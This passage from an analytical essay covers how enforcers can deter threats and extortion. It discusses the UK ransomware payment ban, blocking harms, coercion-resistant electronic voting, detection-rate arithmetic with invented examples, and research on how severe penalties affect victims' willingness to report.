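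There is no evidence yet of what the British measures will achieve. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 60% of respondents to the government's consultation thought a ban would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. Some specialists at a 2025 workshop were more doubtful, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). They argued that most attackers are opportunists who don't target Britain in particular, and that British victims are probably fewer than 10% of the world total. Attackers may also move on to companies that can still pay.

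Worldwide ransom payments fell for the second year running in 2025, to about $820 million, and fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. Because payments were already falling before the British ban, a later fall would not by itself show that the ban had worked.

### Measures that need no report

An enforcer can also inspect possible threateners. Where agents act through programs, it could look for rules for harming others who don't comply. If it inspects agents at random, Alice learns nothing about Bob from being inspected, and he doesn't have to take any risk. But this is the broad search that detection was supposed to make unnecessary, and it works only if the enforcer can obtain the programs and understand them.

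An enforcer needs to know even less about a threat to block its execution. Suppose the enforcer can stop 90% of attempts to wipe out people's savings, perhaps by making banks hold large withdrawals for a day. Even if Bob is certain that Alice will press her button, he faces only a 10% chance of losing $10,000, so he has no reason to pay more than $1,000. In general, if the enforcer blocks a share *b* of attempts to do harm *h*, and the target expects to be safe after paying, a threatener can extract at most (1 − *b*)*h*.

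If the enforcer blocked 99% of attempts, Alice could demand at most $100. Each refusal would still cost her $500 if she had bound herself to press, so she would profit only if more than five in six of her targets paid. Backups similarly reduce what a ransomware attacker can demand, because a company that can restore its files loses less by refusing. But both Bob and Alice have to know about the protection. If Bob doesn't, he may pay anyway, and if Alice doesn't, she may still make the threat.

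Blocking works poorly against threats to reveal a secret, since the threatener can send it to someone in seconds and nobody can take it back. The enforcer may also block harmless actions by mistake. For example, delaying a transfer would hurt an honest customer who is under no threat and needs to move her savings quickly.

The enforcer can also prevent the threatener from learning whether the target has complied. If Alice can't tell whether Bob has complied, she can't make the harm depend on what he does, so he gains nothing by giving in.

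Under a secret ballot, a landlord can order his tenants to vote for a candidate, but he can't find out who obeyed, because each tenant votes alone and leaves without a receipt. Online voting loses this protection, because the landlord can stand beside a tenant or demand the password.

In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005), Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson designed a way to restore it. It works in four steps.

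1. Each voter registers privately and receives a secret credential, a kind of code that makes a vote count.
2. A voter under pressure invents a fake credential, which looks just like a real one to anyone else. She can hand it over or vote with it while the coercer watches.
3. She later votes as she likes with the real credential.
4. The election authorities shuffle the encrypted votes and discard those with fake credentials, without revealing which ones they have discarded.

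This also defeats a coercer who orders someone not to vote, because he can't tell whether she has used her real credential. The scheme needs registration that the coercer can't watch, an anonymous way of sending votes and at least one private moment to vote. The published result can still expose people. If the landlord's candidate gets no votes in a village, the landlord knows that all his tenants there disobeyed. The original design was also slow for large elections, because the counting work grew with the square of the number of votes.

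Hiding whether Bob complied can't protect his $1,000, since Alice will know whether the money has arrived. It works better when she demands something she can't easily observe, such as a vote, a confidential assessment or silence. If Alice orders Bob not to report her, a good reporting system can hide from her whether he obeyed. The random recording in the Bangladeshi factories did this, because a supervisor who saw a "yes" couldn't tell whether the worker had reported him.

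### How often must the enforcer catch a threatener?

An enforcer doesn't have to catch every threatener to make threats unprofitable. Suppose a threat succeeds half the time and brings in $1,000 when it does, so it is worth $500 on average. If the enforcer detects it, the threatener loses any gain and pays a $5,000 penalty. Let *d* be the chance of detection, and assume that it is the same whether or not the target pays. The threatener's average profit is

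$500(1 − *d*) − $5,000*d*.

This is negative when *d* is above 500/5,500, or about 9%. If a refusal also costs the threatener $500, as it does when Alice presses her button, *d* only needs to be above about 4.5%.

Detection here must mean catching and punishing the threatener. Mexican prosecutors opened a file on only about 2.5% of extortions in 2025, and opening a file is only an early step toward punishment. Even if every file led to punishment, a threatener in this example would need to face a penalty of more than $19,500.

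Fairly few reports may be enough to raise the detection rate to 9%. In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, a report raised the chance of detection from 5% to 40%, so the average chance passes 9% once about 12% of targets report. The enforcer needs a lower detection rate if threats are less likely to succeed. If a credible ban on payments reduced the success rate from 50% to 5%, a detection rate of 1% would be enough.

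Targets who refuse to pay and report the threat can protect those who would pay and stay silent. In the same example, even if nobody who pays ever reports, the enforcer can deter the threat by catching the threatener in just over 20% of the cases where the target refuses. This works as long as the threatener can't tell in advance who will refuse. If it chooses targets so well that more than five in six pay and keep quiet, threats remain profitable even if every refusal leads to detection.

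Threateners will also choose how to deliver a threat. The figures below are again invented. The gain and penalty are the same as before, and the threatener loses nothing when the target refuses.

| Method | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of detection | Threatener's average profit | Detection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letter | 50% | 30% | −$1,150 | 9.1% |
| Veiled threat | 30% | 5% | $35 | 5.7% |
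| Private channel | 50% | 2% | $390 | 9.1% |

If threateners used all three methods equally often, the enforcer would detect about 12% of threats, which is above the 9% it seems to need. But a sensible threatener would use the private channel, where the rate is only 2%. When methods work equally well, whether threats are worth making depends on the lowest detection rate among them. Catching more letter writers would achieve nothing here, because letters are already unprofitable.

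If the enforcer raised detection on the private channel to 10%, threateners would switch to veiled threats, which would still earn them a little. To deter those too, the enforcer would have to raise detection of veiled threats from 5% to about 6%. This lower rate would be enough because veiled threats fail more often.

Raising the penalty instead of improving detection has two drawbacks. At a detection rate of 2%, the penalty would have to exceed $24,500 to make the private channel unprofitable, which is more than Alice owns. A heavier penalty also gives threateners more reason to silence their targets.

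Severe punishment can also make reports less useful as evidence. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) modelled an offender with several potential victims. When the punishment is large compared with the gain from the crime, an offender who abuses one person has more reason to leave the others alone, since several accusations would be dangerous. Each victim then has reason to think that nobody else will come forward, and is less willing to report alone. In the model, reports can carry almost no information, and crime remains common. Pei and Strulovici propose reducing the punishment as one remedy.

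*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, a later paper by Pei and Strulovici (2020), found the same problem when a court combines accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one unspecified offence and punishes them severely if so. An enforcer that relies on reports may therefore be unable to make up for poor detection with a very large fine. It can raise the fine more safely when its evidence comes from inspections, which don't depend on what victims expect each other to do.
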